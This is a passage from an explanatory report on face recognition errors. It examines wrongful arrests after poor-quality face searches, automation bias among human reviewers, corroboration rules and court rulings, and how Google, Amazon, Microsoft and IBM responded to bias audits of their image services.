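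The software's part in the case ended after it gave the wrong man a high score, using a picture that nobody should have expected it to handle well. The 93 per cent was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the man. To estimate that probability, someone would have needed to know how often strangers reach that score with equally poor pictures. According to the complaint, the sergeant did not pass on the number of candidates or their scores, or warn that the result was only a lead.

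The investigator phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. A colleague then showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager. The manager had been too busy that night to follow what the man said to the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100 per cent sure. Two days later, a search of licence-plate cameras found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the crime.

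The warrant application included the 93 per cent match and the manager's choice. It left out the phone call, the plate search and her remark that the suspect was a regular, which Dillon was unlikely to be because he lived 300 miles away. The suspect had probably ordered through an app, so McDonald's might have had his name or phone number, but the complaint alleges that the police never asked for its records. A deputy arrested Dillon at home in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

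### Other arrests in Jacksonville

The same sheriff's office obtained a warrant for Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, over a stolen car that someone had sold in a Jacksonville supermarket car park. Prosecutors cited an 85 per cent face match and two eyewitnesses, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026). The witnesses, the buyer and the buyer's brother, had each spent about half an hour with the seller, and both picked Richardson from photographs. His lawyer then produced timesheets showing that Richardson had been at work in North Carolina.

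Richardson says he spent more than 50 days in jail, while the ACLU's complaint says nearly three months. The Atlanta Black Star attributes the difference to a month he spent in a North Carolina jail before the 50 days in Jacksonville.

The sheriff's office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor and points to the two witnesses. The witnesses mattered, but officers showed them Richardson's photograph only because the software had suggested him. The office also described the similarity score as "a probability rating" of how alike the patterns in two photographs are. That wording makes it easy to mistake the score for the probability that the match is correct.

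In June 2026, prosecutors knew of two cases in which the office's searches had helped identify the wrong suspect. In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported a third, involving a 38-year-old man it calls Nick. The case cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter.

### From Detroit to Southampton

Robert Williams's case was the first to become public. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours, according to the ACLU's *What's At Stake* (2024). Somebody had stolen watches from a shop in 2018, and the police had a dim still of a man in a baseball cap. The New York Times later reported that the facial recognition search returned 243 photographs and ranked an old driving-licence picture of Williams ninth. The person who ran the search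 chose him as the best match. A security contractor who had seen the thief only on video then picked him from a set of photographs.

At least 242 of those 243 candidates were wrong, as anyone using such a list should expect. The software ranked eight pictures above Williams's, so a person decided to pursue him.

Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail over a December 2020 attack on a security guard at a railway station near St Louis. The ACLU dates his arrest to August 2021, while the Federation of American Scientists dates it to 2020, probably because the attack happened that year. The image run through the software showed a hooded man with a surgical mask over part of his face, according to a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025. The software still returned several names. The guard had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing, and body-camera footage showed officers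 steering him towards Gatlin's photograph.

In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. According to The New York Times, the software returned six candidates from a grainy video still, all of them Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair. The woman picked Williams from a photo line-up. She had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter, and phone records placed Williams about 12 miles away. A face search does not compare height or weight, but the detectives had descriptions of both men.

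Police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a warrant for Angela Lipps over bank fraud there, although she had never been to the state. The local broadcaster WDAY reported that a detective compared the suspect's image with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures, and judged that her face, build and hair matched. US marshals arrested her in Tennessee. Her bank records later showed that she had been there at the time of the fraud.

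She was in jail from 14 July to 24 December 2025, according to WDAY, which is 163 days, or a little over five months. The Federation puts her time in jail at nearly six months, and McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, at six. Reports of less than four months count only the 108 days she spent in Tennessee waiting for officers to collect her. She lost her home because she could not pay her bills. Fargo police deny wrongdoing in her $10 million lawsuit, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

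British police made a similar mistake with a man of South Asian heritage. According to Wilding and Booth, officers arrested him for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after a retrospective search incorrectly matched him with someone else. The original report by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, from February 2026, identified him as a software engineer from Southampton and the city as Milton Keynes. Thames Valley Police responded that officers had made their own visual assessment after the match. Procedure required this check, but the officers made the same mistake as the software.

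### Rite Aid's watchlist

Poor images in a face recognition database can do as much damage as a poor image used to search it. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used live face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. In a complaint published in December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said the company had added tens of thousands of people to its database, often using low-quality images from security cameras and employees' phones. Staff had instructions to add as many people as possible.

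The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy before using it and didn't track false positives afterwards. Employees received little training, and the alerts usually had no score to show how strong the match was. Employees followed customers, told them to leave, or searched them, including an 11-year-old girl.

One picture in the gallery set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. No single shoplifter could have made all those visits. A weekly count of alerts per picture would have exposed the problem, even to staff who knew nothing about face recognition, and deleting the picture would have stopped those alerts.

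Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology in its shops. The Federation notes that the company had used it mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods, so customers there would have faced most of the errors even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone.

### How well people match unfamiliar faces

People often make mistakes when matching photographs of strangers. They recognise their friends even in terrible photographs, which may be why a quick visual check sounds like a strong safeguard. In 1999 the psychologist Vicki Bruce and colleagues showed volunteers a good-quality video still of a man and ten photographs, and asked whether he was among them. The volunteers were wrong about 30 per cent of the time, whether he was there or not. In the same year, Mike Burton and colleagues tested people on poor security video. Those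 who knew the people on screen did very well, while police officers experienced in identification did as badly as others who didn't know them.

Practice at matching faces helps less than people might expect. David White and colleagues found in 2014 that Australian passport officers accepted 14 per cent of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. The officers did no better than students on the tests that both groups took, and their accuracy was unrelated to their length of service.

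The closest experiment to a police search is another by White and colleagues, from 2015. They gave people lists of candidates that face recognition software had selected from a large passport database. Students made errors on about half of the searches, and so did passport officers who used the system daily. Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better, but still made errors on roughly 30 per cent of searches. The ACLU's complaint gives the same figure for professional examiners.

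Examiners do much better with more time and fewer pictures. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues gave several groups 20 difficult pairs of photographs and up to three months to judge them. The scores below are the probability of rating two photographs of the same person as more likely to match than photographs of two different people. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Group | Median score |
|---|---|
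| Forensic facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who make faster comparisons | 0.87 |
| People with exceptional natural ability | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm tested (2017) | 0.96 |

The algorithm matched the best human group in 2017, and the software has improved much since. The Federation concludes from results like this that software now makes most of its mistakes on hard images, and that a person who is worse than the software at judging those images may be unable to correct them. A detective who glances at two photographs would probably rank nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

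Combining people and software can still help. When Phillips and colleagues averaged an examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores, the result was more accurate than two examiners together. But those examiners judged the pictures without knowing the algorithm's scores, while a police reviewer usually sees a candidate because the software has already chosen it.

### What a suggested answer does to the reviewer

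Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output over other evidence. Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann tested it in 2018 by showing people pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or as two different people. Most labels were right, but accuracy fell in all three experiments when a label was wrong.

To learn how the labels have this effect, John Howard and colleagues asked 376 volunteers in 2020 to rate how similar two faces were, telling some that a computer or a person had already made a decision about the pair. Knowing the decision shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale. Volunteers could separate matching from non-matching pairs as well as before, so they were still looking at the faces, but they had changed how much similarity they required before calling two faces a match.

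In effect, a reviewer also has a threshold, and a reported match lowers it. This matters in police searches because the software presents every wrong candidate as a possible match. Suppose a reviewer's impressions of similarity for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve, and the reviewer accepts pairs more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The reviewer would then wrongly accept 7 per cent of the pairs. If a suggested match lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation, that rises to 16 per cent.

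The volunteers trusted computers more than people to identify faces, but a decision attributed to a person influenced their ratings as much as one attributed to a computer. Hiding the software's role from a reviewer would therefore not remove the bias if the reviewer still knew somebody had found a match. A safer procedure would mix the candidate with similar faces and withhold the scores and the case file. The volunteers had nothing at stake, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be among detectives. Pressure to solve a case could make detectives more suggestible, or the prospect of a lawsuit could make them more careful.

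### Why look-alikes fool the witness too

Reviewing a match from a huge gallery is harder than the task in most of these experiments, because even if the culprit isn't in the gallery, the best match among millions of strangers will probably look a lot like him.

The police then often show this look-alike's picture to a witness. In a photo line-up, they place the suspect's picture among five or so "fillers", pictures of people known to be innocent. Fillers usually resemble the suspect, so his picture does not stand out. But as the ACLU of Minnesota points out, the picture from the face search is likely to look more like the culprit than the fillers do. A witness with a good memory of the culprit's face may therefore pick the wrong man.

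A hypothetical example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose witnesses pick the culprit 60 per cent of the time when he is in the line-up, and mistakenly pick someone 50 per cent of the time when he is not. In an ordinary line-up of six, an innocent suspect gets a sixth of those mistaken picks, so witnesses choose him about 8 per cent of the time. They are therefore about seven times as likely to choose a guilty suspect as an innocent one. If the innocent suspect looks like the culprit and draws 80 per cent of the mistaken picks, witnesses choose him 40 per cent of the time, and they are only 1.5 times as likely to choose a guilty suspect.

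If the police initially think a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, a witness's pick raises the probability of guilt to 88 per cent in the ordinary line-up but only to 60 per cent in the other. A second witness's pick would raise these figures to 98 and 69 per cent, even if the witnesses never spoke to each other. This may have happened to Richardson, because both witnesses could have been responding to the same resemblance.

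Timesheets, phone locations and bank records do not depend on what somebody looks like, so an error in a face search does not affect them. In Dillon's case, the only check of this kind was the plate-camera search, which did not find his car. That doesn't prove he was elsewhere, but a judge could have weighed it.

### How many cases there are

The ACLU's July 2026 complaint counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face recognition results. It names 14 of the people. The fifteenth is probably Jason Killinger, who appears on a list from the ACLU of Georgia. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested him in 2023 after a match from a casino's software. Nick's case in Jacksonville became public later, and the complaint doesn't mention Alain Vizcay Osorio, the plaintiff in the Kentucky case discussed below. These two cases bring the total to at least 17.

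Older counts are lower. The AI Incident Database recorded at least eight people in January 2025, and the Federation recorded at least nine in March 2026. Some of the arrests added since are years old, so the rise doesn't mean that errors doubled in that time. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma went to jail in June 2021 on warrants from Maryland, but her case did not become public until April 2026.

Police can also keep the search out of the record. The ACLU of Maryland says officers concealed the search from the court when applying for warrants against Williams. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief supporting the defendant, says a detective in a murder case wrote that police had "received an identification" and left out the software behind it. A Reno detective testified that she was told not to write a report after concluding that a colleague had wrongly jailed Killinger, according to court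 records listed in the AI Incident Database.

The known cases are probably also unrepresentative. Dillon, Richardson and Lipps all lived hundreds of miles from the crime and could prove it. An innocent person who lives two streets away and was home alone has no such proof, and may accept a plea bargain without learning that a face search took place. Most of the people wrongly arrested in the known cases are Black, which is consistent with the higher false positive rates for Black people in laboratory tests. But there are too few cases to tell how much of this is due to the software's bias and how much to police decisions about whom to pursue.

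Nobody knows how many arrests have followed a face search, so the known wrongful arrests can't be used to calculate an error rate. New York's police alone made 2,878 such arrests in their first five years of using the software, according to the Federation. If 1 per cent of those were wrong, that would be 29, more than the known total for the whole country. The real figure could be far lower or higher. The cases are better evidence of how errors get past human checks, because court papers record what each person knew and what they did next.

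### Would corroboration rules prevent the harm?

Many defenders of the technology blame these arrests on police who treated a lead as proof. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, takes this view of the Florida cases. The evidence for it is good. A phone call to his employer would probably have cleared Richardson, and measuring Trevis Williams's height would have raised serious doubts that he was the suspect. The ACLU, which wants much tighter limits on the technology, also says none of its 15 cases involved meaningful independent corroboration before the arrest.

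Several of the departments already had a rule against relying on a result alone. Jacksonville Beach's written order, in force since April 2022, described results as "strictly investigative leads" and forbade officers to act solely on them. St Louis warned its officers not to use a result as the sole basis for any decision. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* reports that Clearview's own terms include a similar condition. The detective in the Ohio case had been warned that his result was only a lead.

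Most of these rules forbid relying on the software alone, and an officer can comply by adding a line-up. The Jacksonville Beach order did not define independent evidence or set a minimum quality for the probe image. It also did not require a supervisor to review the application or officers to tell the judge about the software's limits. An officer who believed that the manager had confirmed the match could have thought he was following the order.

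Detroit and Indiana now have a stricter rule, which forbids an arrest based only on a face search followed by a photo line-up. Detroit introduced safeguards when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit for $300,000, according to Action News Jax. In *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, the ACLU asks Maryland police forces to go slightly further and forbid an arrest based only on a face search followed by any human identification. That wording would also cover an identification made by a detective comparing two photographs, as in Lipps's case.

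On the facts alleged, the stricter rule would have blocked the arrests of Dillon and Robert Williams. It would also block some correct arrests where police have only a picture and a witness, and no one has counted how many. Some people would accept a higher risk of arresting the wrong man for a crime like the one in Jacksonville Beach, but a wrongful arrest leaves the real offender free, and in Dillon's case the police had other leads.

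None of the known Detroit arrests happened after February 2023. This is only weak evidence that the city's reforms work, because cases have taken up to five years to become public.

Courts can hold police accountable when internal rules fail to. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the town of Florence. Police had jailed Osorio over an attempt to cash a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the search had returned two different men and that the lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer chose Osorio. Kilmer's department, too, had a policy of treating matches only as leads.

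Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). At this stage, he also refused Kilmer qualified immunity, which shields officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. A judge must assume this early in a case that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling lets the case continue without deciding what happened.

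The ruling might not help someone a witness has also picked out. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The victim had picked her from a line-up that followed a face search. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025, finding that the officer had not immediately known of evidence that would have ruled her out, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Her lawyer said she would appeal.

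## What Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM did about known errors

Anyone can try the image services that the largest technology companies sell, but most specialist vendors deal only with police forces, schools and other institutions. So journalists and researchers have found some of the best-known errors in products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, although other companies supply most police software. The four companies responded by repairing the model, blocking the output that caused offence, or restricting who could use the product.

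### Gender classifiers that improved within months

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three services that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and they split the scale into a lighter and a darker half. The portraits were easy test images because nearly everyone faced the camera in good light.

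The table gives the share of each group that the software misclassified in the spring of 2017. The last column comes from a repeat test in August 2018, which added Amazon and a small face recognition company called Kairos.

| Company | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ (China) | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
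| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | – | – | – | – | 22.5% |
| Amazon | – | – | – | – | 31.4% |

The services' overall error rates in 2017 were only 6 to 12 per cent, but the rates were much higher for darker-skinned women, who appeared in 21 per cent of the portraits and accounted for between 61 and 72 per cent of the errors.

A company could easily have missed the problem in its own tests. In IJB-A, a set of faces the US government had released for testing, 59 per cent of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4 per cent were darker-skinned women. At the error rates in the table, IBM's service would have misclassified about 5 per cent of people in a test with that mix, compared with 12 per cent of the parliamentarians.

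To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where lighter-skinned and darker-skinned members had similar portraits. Microsoft's service made no mistakes on South African men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women. The South African group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

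The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, two months before publishing them with the companies' names. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) then tested the new versions on the same portraits. Microsoft's service misclassified about four of the 271 darker-skinned women, down from about 56 in 2017. The three companies' new versions were no less accurate for the other groups.

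The companies had not received the portraits, so they could not have trained on them. But they could have rebuilt the collection from the description in the 2018 paper and tuned their software to portraits of that kind. Only a test on different pictures of an equally varied group would rule that out.

IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on a copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers that its software gave with at least 99 per cent confidence. In 2017 its software had given lower confidence scores for darker-skinned women than for any other group, so this probably excluded many of the hardest faces. A customer who needs an answer for every face would get an error rate closer to 17.0 per cent.

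The companies named in the first audit performed much better than Amazon and Kairos, which it had left out. This suggests that public exposure had an effect, but doesn't prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's software in 2017. Both might have started out worse and improved a great deal by 2018.

### Amazon's objections

In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran the company's artificial intelligence work, called the repeat audit misleading. He mainly objected that guessing a person's gender and matching a face are separate functions, with different technology and training data. He was right that the audit did not measure false matches. But an improvement in one function also doesn't carry over to the other. In 2019, after Microsoft and IBM had repaired their gender classifiers, NIST still found differences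 between demographic groups in most face matchers.

Wood also said that the auditors had used an outdated version, since Amazon had released a major update in November 2018. Amazon had tested the new version on more than 12,000 pictures, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in how accurately it classified gender. A gap as large as the one in the audit would have been obvious, but a smaller one might not have been, because error rates of 1 and 2 per cent are not significantly different with 1,000 people in each group. Amazon also sorted people by ethnicity, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had graded skin tone directly because it can vary widely within an ethnic group.

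Amazon tested its face matching by comparing portraits from parliamentary websites with a million other pictures, and found no false matches at a threshold of 99. Amazon's post doesn't give the share of true matches the software found at that threshold, so readers can't tell how many it missed.

Independent testing could have settled these questions. Wood said that Rekognition was a large cloud system that nobody could download and run elsewhere, and offered to work with NIST on another kind of test. His explanation may well be accurate, but customers still had to rely on Amazon's account of its own product, while they could compare other vendors in NIST's tables.

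### The gorillas missing from Google Photos

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, said the software had once labelled people of all races as dogs. He promised longer-term work on recognising dark-skinned faces, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In the meantime Google stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla.

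Google's block was still in place eight years later. *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) tested four companies' photo apps on 44 pictures of people, animals and everyday objects. Google's app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app gave the same results, except that it found a picture of Gorilla Tape by reading the word on the roll. Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals, and Amazon's app returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla".

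Blocking a label has the same effect as raising its threshold so high that nothing can reach it, which removes every correct answer along with the false positives. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm", and for a photo album this is reasonable. Few people need to search for a gorilla, and in a service this large even a very rare error affects somebody. If users had stored a trillion pictures of people, an error rate of one in a billion would produce a thousand insulting labels. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and later co-founded its Ethical AI group, supported removing the label, at least for a while.

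The makers of a gun detector can't block the label that causes errors, because customers are paying for software that labels guns. A police facial recognition search has no such label to block, since it may return any person in the gallery by mistake.

Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had trained the software on too few pictures of Black people and had asked too few employees to try the app before its release. If they are right, the error came from the kind of gap in training data described earlier, and more varied pictures should have reduced it. Google said it had diversified its image collections, but it never turned the label back on, so nobody outside the company can check whether the improved software would still make the mistake.

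Some evidence suggests that Google's software can recognise gorillas. Google Lens, which searches the web for pictures like the one a user shows it, also would not name a gorilla when Wired tested it in 2018 or when the Times did in 2023. But in the Times's test, the similar pictures it returned for a gorilla were of other gorillas. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, suspected that Google and Apple could by then distinguish primates from people but did not want to risk their reputations on it. The Lens result doesn't show that unblocking the label would have been safe, because finding similar pictures of gorillas is easier than never mistaking a person for one.

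Google has since added Ask Photos, which uses its Gemini models to answer questions about a user's pictures. Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* says the feature is experimental and may give inaccurate or inappropriate answers. No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2023 test using Ask Photos, so it is unclear whether the block still applies there.

Google found a similar error in a product closer to surveillance, its Nest home-security camera, which tells the owner whether a visitor is familiar. During internal tests, the camera mistook some Black people for animals, according to a former employee who spoke to The New York Times. Google fixed the fault before customers received the feature. The account comes from one unnamed person and includes no figures, but it suggests that testing before release can catch such an error when the testers include the people it affects.

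### A thermometer labelled as a gun

Google sells Cloud Vision, a service that labels customers' pictures. One of its errors involved deciding whether an object was a gun, as a weapon detector must. In April 2020, the research group AlgorithmWatch tested the service on pictures of people holding infrared thermometers. Kayser-Bril's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports that Cloud Vision labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person with a thermometer "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device".

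Those were two different photographs, so something other than skin colour might have caused the difference. AlgorithmWatch therefore edited a single picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, which the service had labelled "gun". When a salmon-coloured tint was laid over the hand, the label changed to "monocular". Only the colour of the hand had changed, so it did affect the label in this picture.

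Kayser-Bril thinks that dark-skinned people probably appeared more often in violent scenes in the training data, which is possible, but nobody outside Google could check. The tint also changed the contrast between the hand and the dark object in it, which might have altered the object's apparent outline. Either cause would be a fault in a weapon detector. A developer would have to balance the scenes in the training data to fix the first, and add more pictures of objects that are hard to tell from the hand to fix the second.

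Google apologised within days, and by 6 April the service no longer returned "gun" for the picture. Tracy Frey, a director at the company, said that the service had wrongly labelled some objects as firearms "across a range of skin tones" and that Google had found no evidence of systemic bias. Agathe Balayn, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, tried several pictures and also thought the service might be inaccurate without being statistically biased, but she cautioned that only more rigorous testing could tell. Such a test would need roughly 1,100 independent pictures of each group to distinguish reliably between a false "gun" rate of 4 per cent for one group and 2 per cent for another.

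Frey said that Google had adjusted the confidence scores, and Kayser-Bril later wrote that the service showed the gun label only when its confidence was high. In effect, Google had raised the threshold for guns, which is somewhere between repairing the label and blocking it. Google did not publish how many real guns the service missed after the change. Such misses would matter in a school, though they hardly matter to someone sorting holiday pictures.

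Deborah Raji, who led the repeat audit of gender classifiers, told AlgorithmWatch that weapon detectors in American schools and shops could easily have the same biases, since most are built much like Google's service. This is a good reason to test those products by skin colour, but it doesn't show that they are biased, because ZeroEyes and Omnilert train their own detectors on their own pictures.

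The adjustment affected one label, and other labels still produced errors. *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a later test in which Kayser-Bril found that Cloud Vision labelled a drawing of dark-skinned cartoon characters "Mammals" but did not use that label for a lighter-skinned version. For most of the other cartoon characters he tried, darkening the skin was enough to produce an animal label. An iPhone also labelled the dark-skinned characters as animals, although a slight change to the picture removed the label. A white colleague said that her phone had labelled her children as animals too. Tests on cartoons don't give an error rate for CCTV, but these results make it less likely that Google had removed the cause of the first error.

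### Twenty-eight members of Congress

The ACLU's test of Rekognition came closest to police work because it matched faces against arrest photographs. In the test, which cost $12.33, the organisation used Amazon's default settings to search 25,000 of these photographs for all 535 members of Congress (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

The 28 false matches amount to 5.2 per cent of the searches. If the errors were independent, the software wrongly matched about one in 465,000 pairs of different people. Even at that low rate, a database with ten times as many arrest photographs would produce a false match in about 42 per cent of searches.

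People of colour made up about 20 per cent of Congress and 11 of the 28 members whom the software matched. If every member had been equally likely to be matched, the chance of 11 or more being people of colour would have been about 1.5 per cent. Part of the difference could come from the arrest photographs, if people of colour were more common in them than in Congress. The ACLU did not separate the effect of the photographs from that of the software, but a police force that searches arrest photographs would have the same problem in either case.

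Amazon answered that the test had used the wrong confidence threshold. In a post on 27 July 2018, the company wrote that the default of 80% suited many general uses but not public safety, for which it recommended 99% (reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, 2018). In its first statement, the day before, Amazon had said that it guided police customers to 95%, according to a timeline by the ACLU (2018). In June 2017, the company had published instructions, written with the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, for searching arrest photographs at 85%.

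The objection is partly valid, because a threshold of 99 would have produced fewer false matches than 80, and a test at the default setting does not show how the software performs at its strictest. But the test does show what a customer would get without reading the documentation, and Amazon's earlier advice suggests that even well-informed customers might not have chosen 99.

Menegus, in *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined*, pointed out that Washington County, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, did not follow the recommendation either. According to Business Insider, the county's system had no threshold and showed deputies five possible matches for every search, even if the matches were weak, without scores.

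Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* reports more than 1,000 searches by more than 150 officers in the county in a year, and dozens of arrests. Some searches started from an artist's sketch. Amazon told The Washington Post that using sketches did not break its rules, but that it would expect police to pay close attention to the confidence level of any match. The deputies could not do this because the system did not show them the confidence level.

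### Withdrawal from police work

In June 2018, before the test, nearly 70 organisations, 19 groups of investors and some Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling to the police. The investors warned that the product could hurt the share price, but Amazon kept selling it to the police for two more years.

In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft changed their policies on face recognition within days of one another. None of them had just discovered a new fault in its software, but protests over racism and policing were under way in the United States. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and shut down the service. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a federal law regulated it.

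Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely. AWS's current terms still bar police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. For law enforcement agencies in general, the terms also require a trained person to examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on a match. The agency must tell the public that it uses face recognition, and it may not follow one person for a sustained period without a warrant or a similar review, except in an emergency.

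The wording suggests that an agency such as the FBI, which is not an ordinary police department, could compare faces under these conditions. The trade publication FedScoop discovered an FBI project involving Rekognition but could not establish whether it included faces, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon of 2 minds with law enforcement deals*. Amazon told Computer Weekly that it had not relaxed the ban. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reports that a former employee, Charles Forrest, has claimed in a British lawsuit that the company sold Rekognition's face recognition to UK police, which Amazon also denies.

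The ban covers one function of one product, and Amazon still does a lot of business with the police. Biometric Update's *Amazon’s quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* describes emails in which an AWS sales team promoted other companies' tools to police departments on the American west coast. The tools included Veritone's software for searching video and tracking faces, and ZeroEyes' gun detector, which mistook the clarinet in Oviedo for a rifle. Amazon is not held responsible for the accuracy of these products as it was for Rekognition's, even when it helps sell them.

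Microsoft forbids state and local police in the United States, and anyone acting for them, to use its services for face recognition. Police anywhere are forbidden to use the services for real-time recognition on body-worn or other mobile cameras, and a more general rule forbids identifying people in real time without their consent. Customers need Microsoft's approval to identify anyone by their face. These rules seem to allow an American federal agency or a foreign police force to search stored pictures if Microsoft approves.

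In 2022 Microsoft announced, in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, that it was removing its classifiers of sensitive attributes, including the gender classifier that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested. Customers may no longer use its services to infer a person's gender. Microsoft had already reduced the classifier's error rate to 1.5 per cent for the group it had served worst, so its reasons for the withdrawal must have gone beyond accuracy. A company's decision to stop offering a function is therefore poor evidence that it could not make the function work.

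### Could the companies have fixed the errors?

The gender classifiers are the best evidence that large technology companies could greatly reduce these errors, at least for clear portraits and a simple question, though critics sometimes say they could not. Microsoft cut its error rate on darker-skinned women by more than nine-tenths in about six months, once outsiders had measured the errors and were about to publish the result. IBM had the same warning and cut its rate by about half.

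IBM and Microsoft both credited more varied training data for their improvements, but neither published the data, so nobody else can tell how much of the gain came from new pictures and how much from changes to the model. Other vendors can't copy the method, and customers can't check whether the new data includes people like those on their own cameras. The companies may not fully know what produced the gain either. The Federation of American Scientists points out that developers collect so many training pictures, often from sources they don't control, that the data is difficult to audit or correct.

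Collecting better data has also raised ethical problems. In 2019, Google wanted more dark-skinned faces in the training data for a phone feature, and its contractors reportedly approached homeless people and students for face scans. Google executives called this very disturbing. IBM built a more varied collection from photographs posted on Flickr, without asking the people in them. The Federation expects developers to reduce but not eliminate bias in the near term.

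The companies' other defence is that they do not control what customers do. Amazon did not choose its customers' cameras, or the sketches that deputies in Oregon searched with. But Rekognition runs on Amazon's computers, so the company can decide which requests to answer. It could have required a threshold of 99 for police accounts, or rejected faces below a certain size, as Corsight's software now does for watchlist pictures in Essex. Amazon's current conditions for law enforcement agencies include training and public disclosure, but no minimum threshold or image quality. If the company can forbid police departments to compare faces at all, it could also require its recommended threshold in the contract.

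Leaving the police market was probably easier than fixing the errors. The Federation put the world market for face recognition at almost $9 billion in 2025. Many vendors share that market, so police sales could only have been a small part of Amazon's or Microsoft's income, yet one wrongful arrest could damage the rest of their business. Cognitec and Corsight can't give up face recognition so easily, because it is what they sell.

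By withdrawing from police sales, the companies also lost much of their reason to test their software on CCTV stills, or to let anybody else do so. Nobody has published an independent test of Amazon's or Microsoft's current face matching on the kind of picture that led to the arrests of Robert Williams and Robert Dillon, so it is unclear whether their software works better than the products that police forces now use or fails on the same images.
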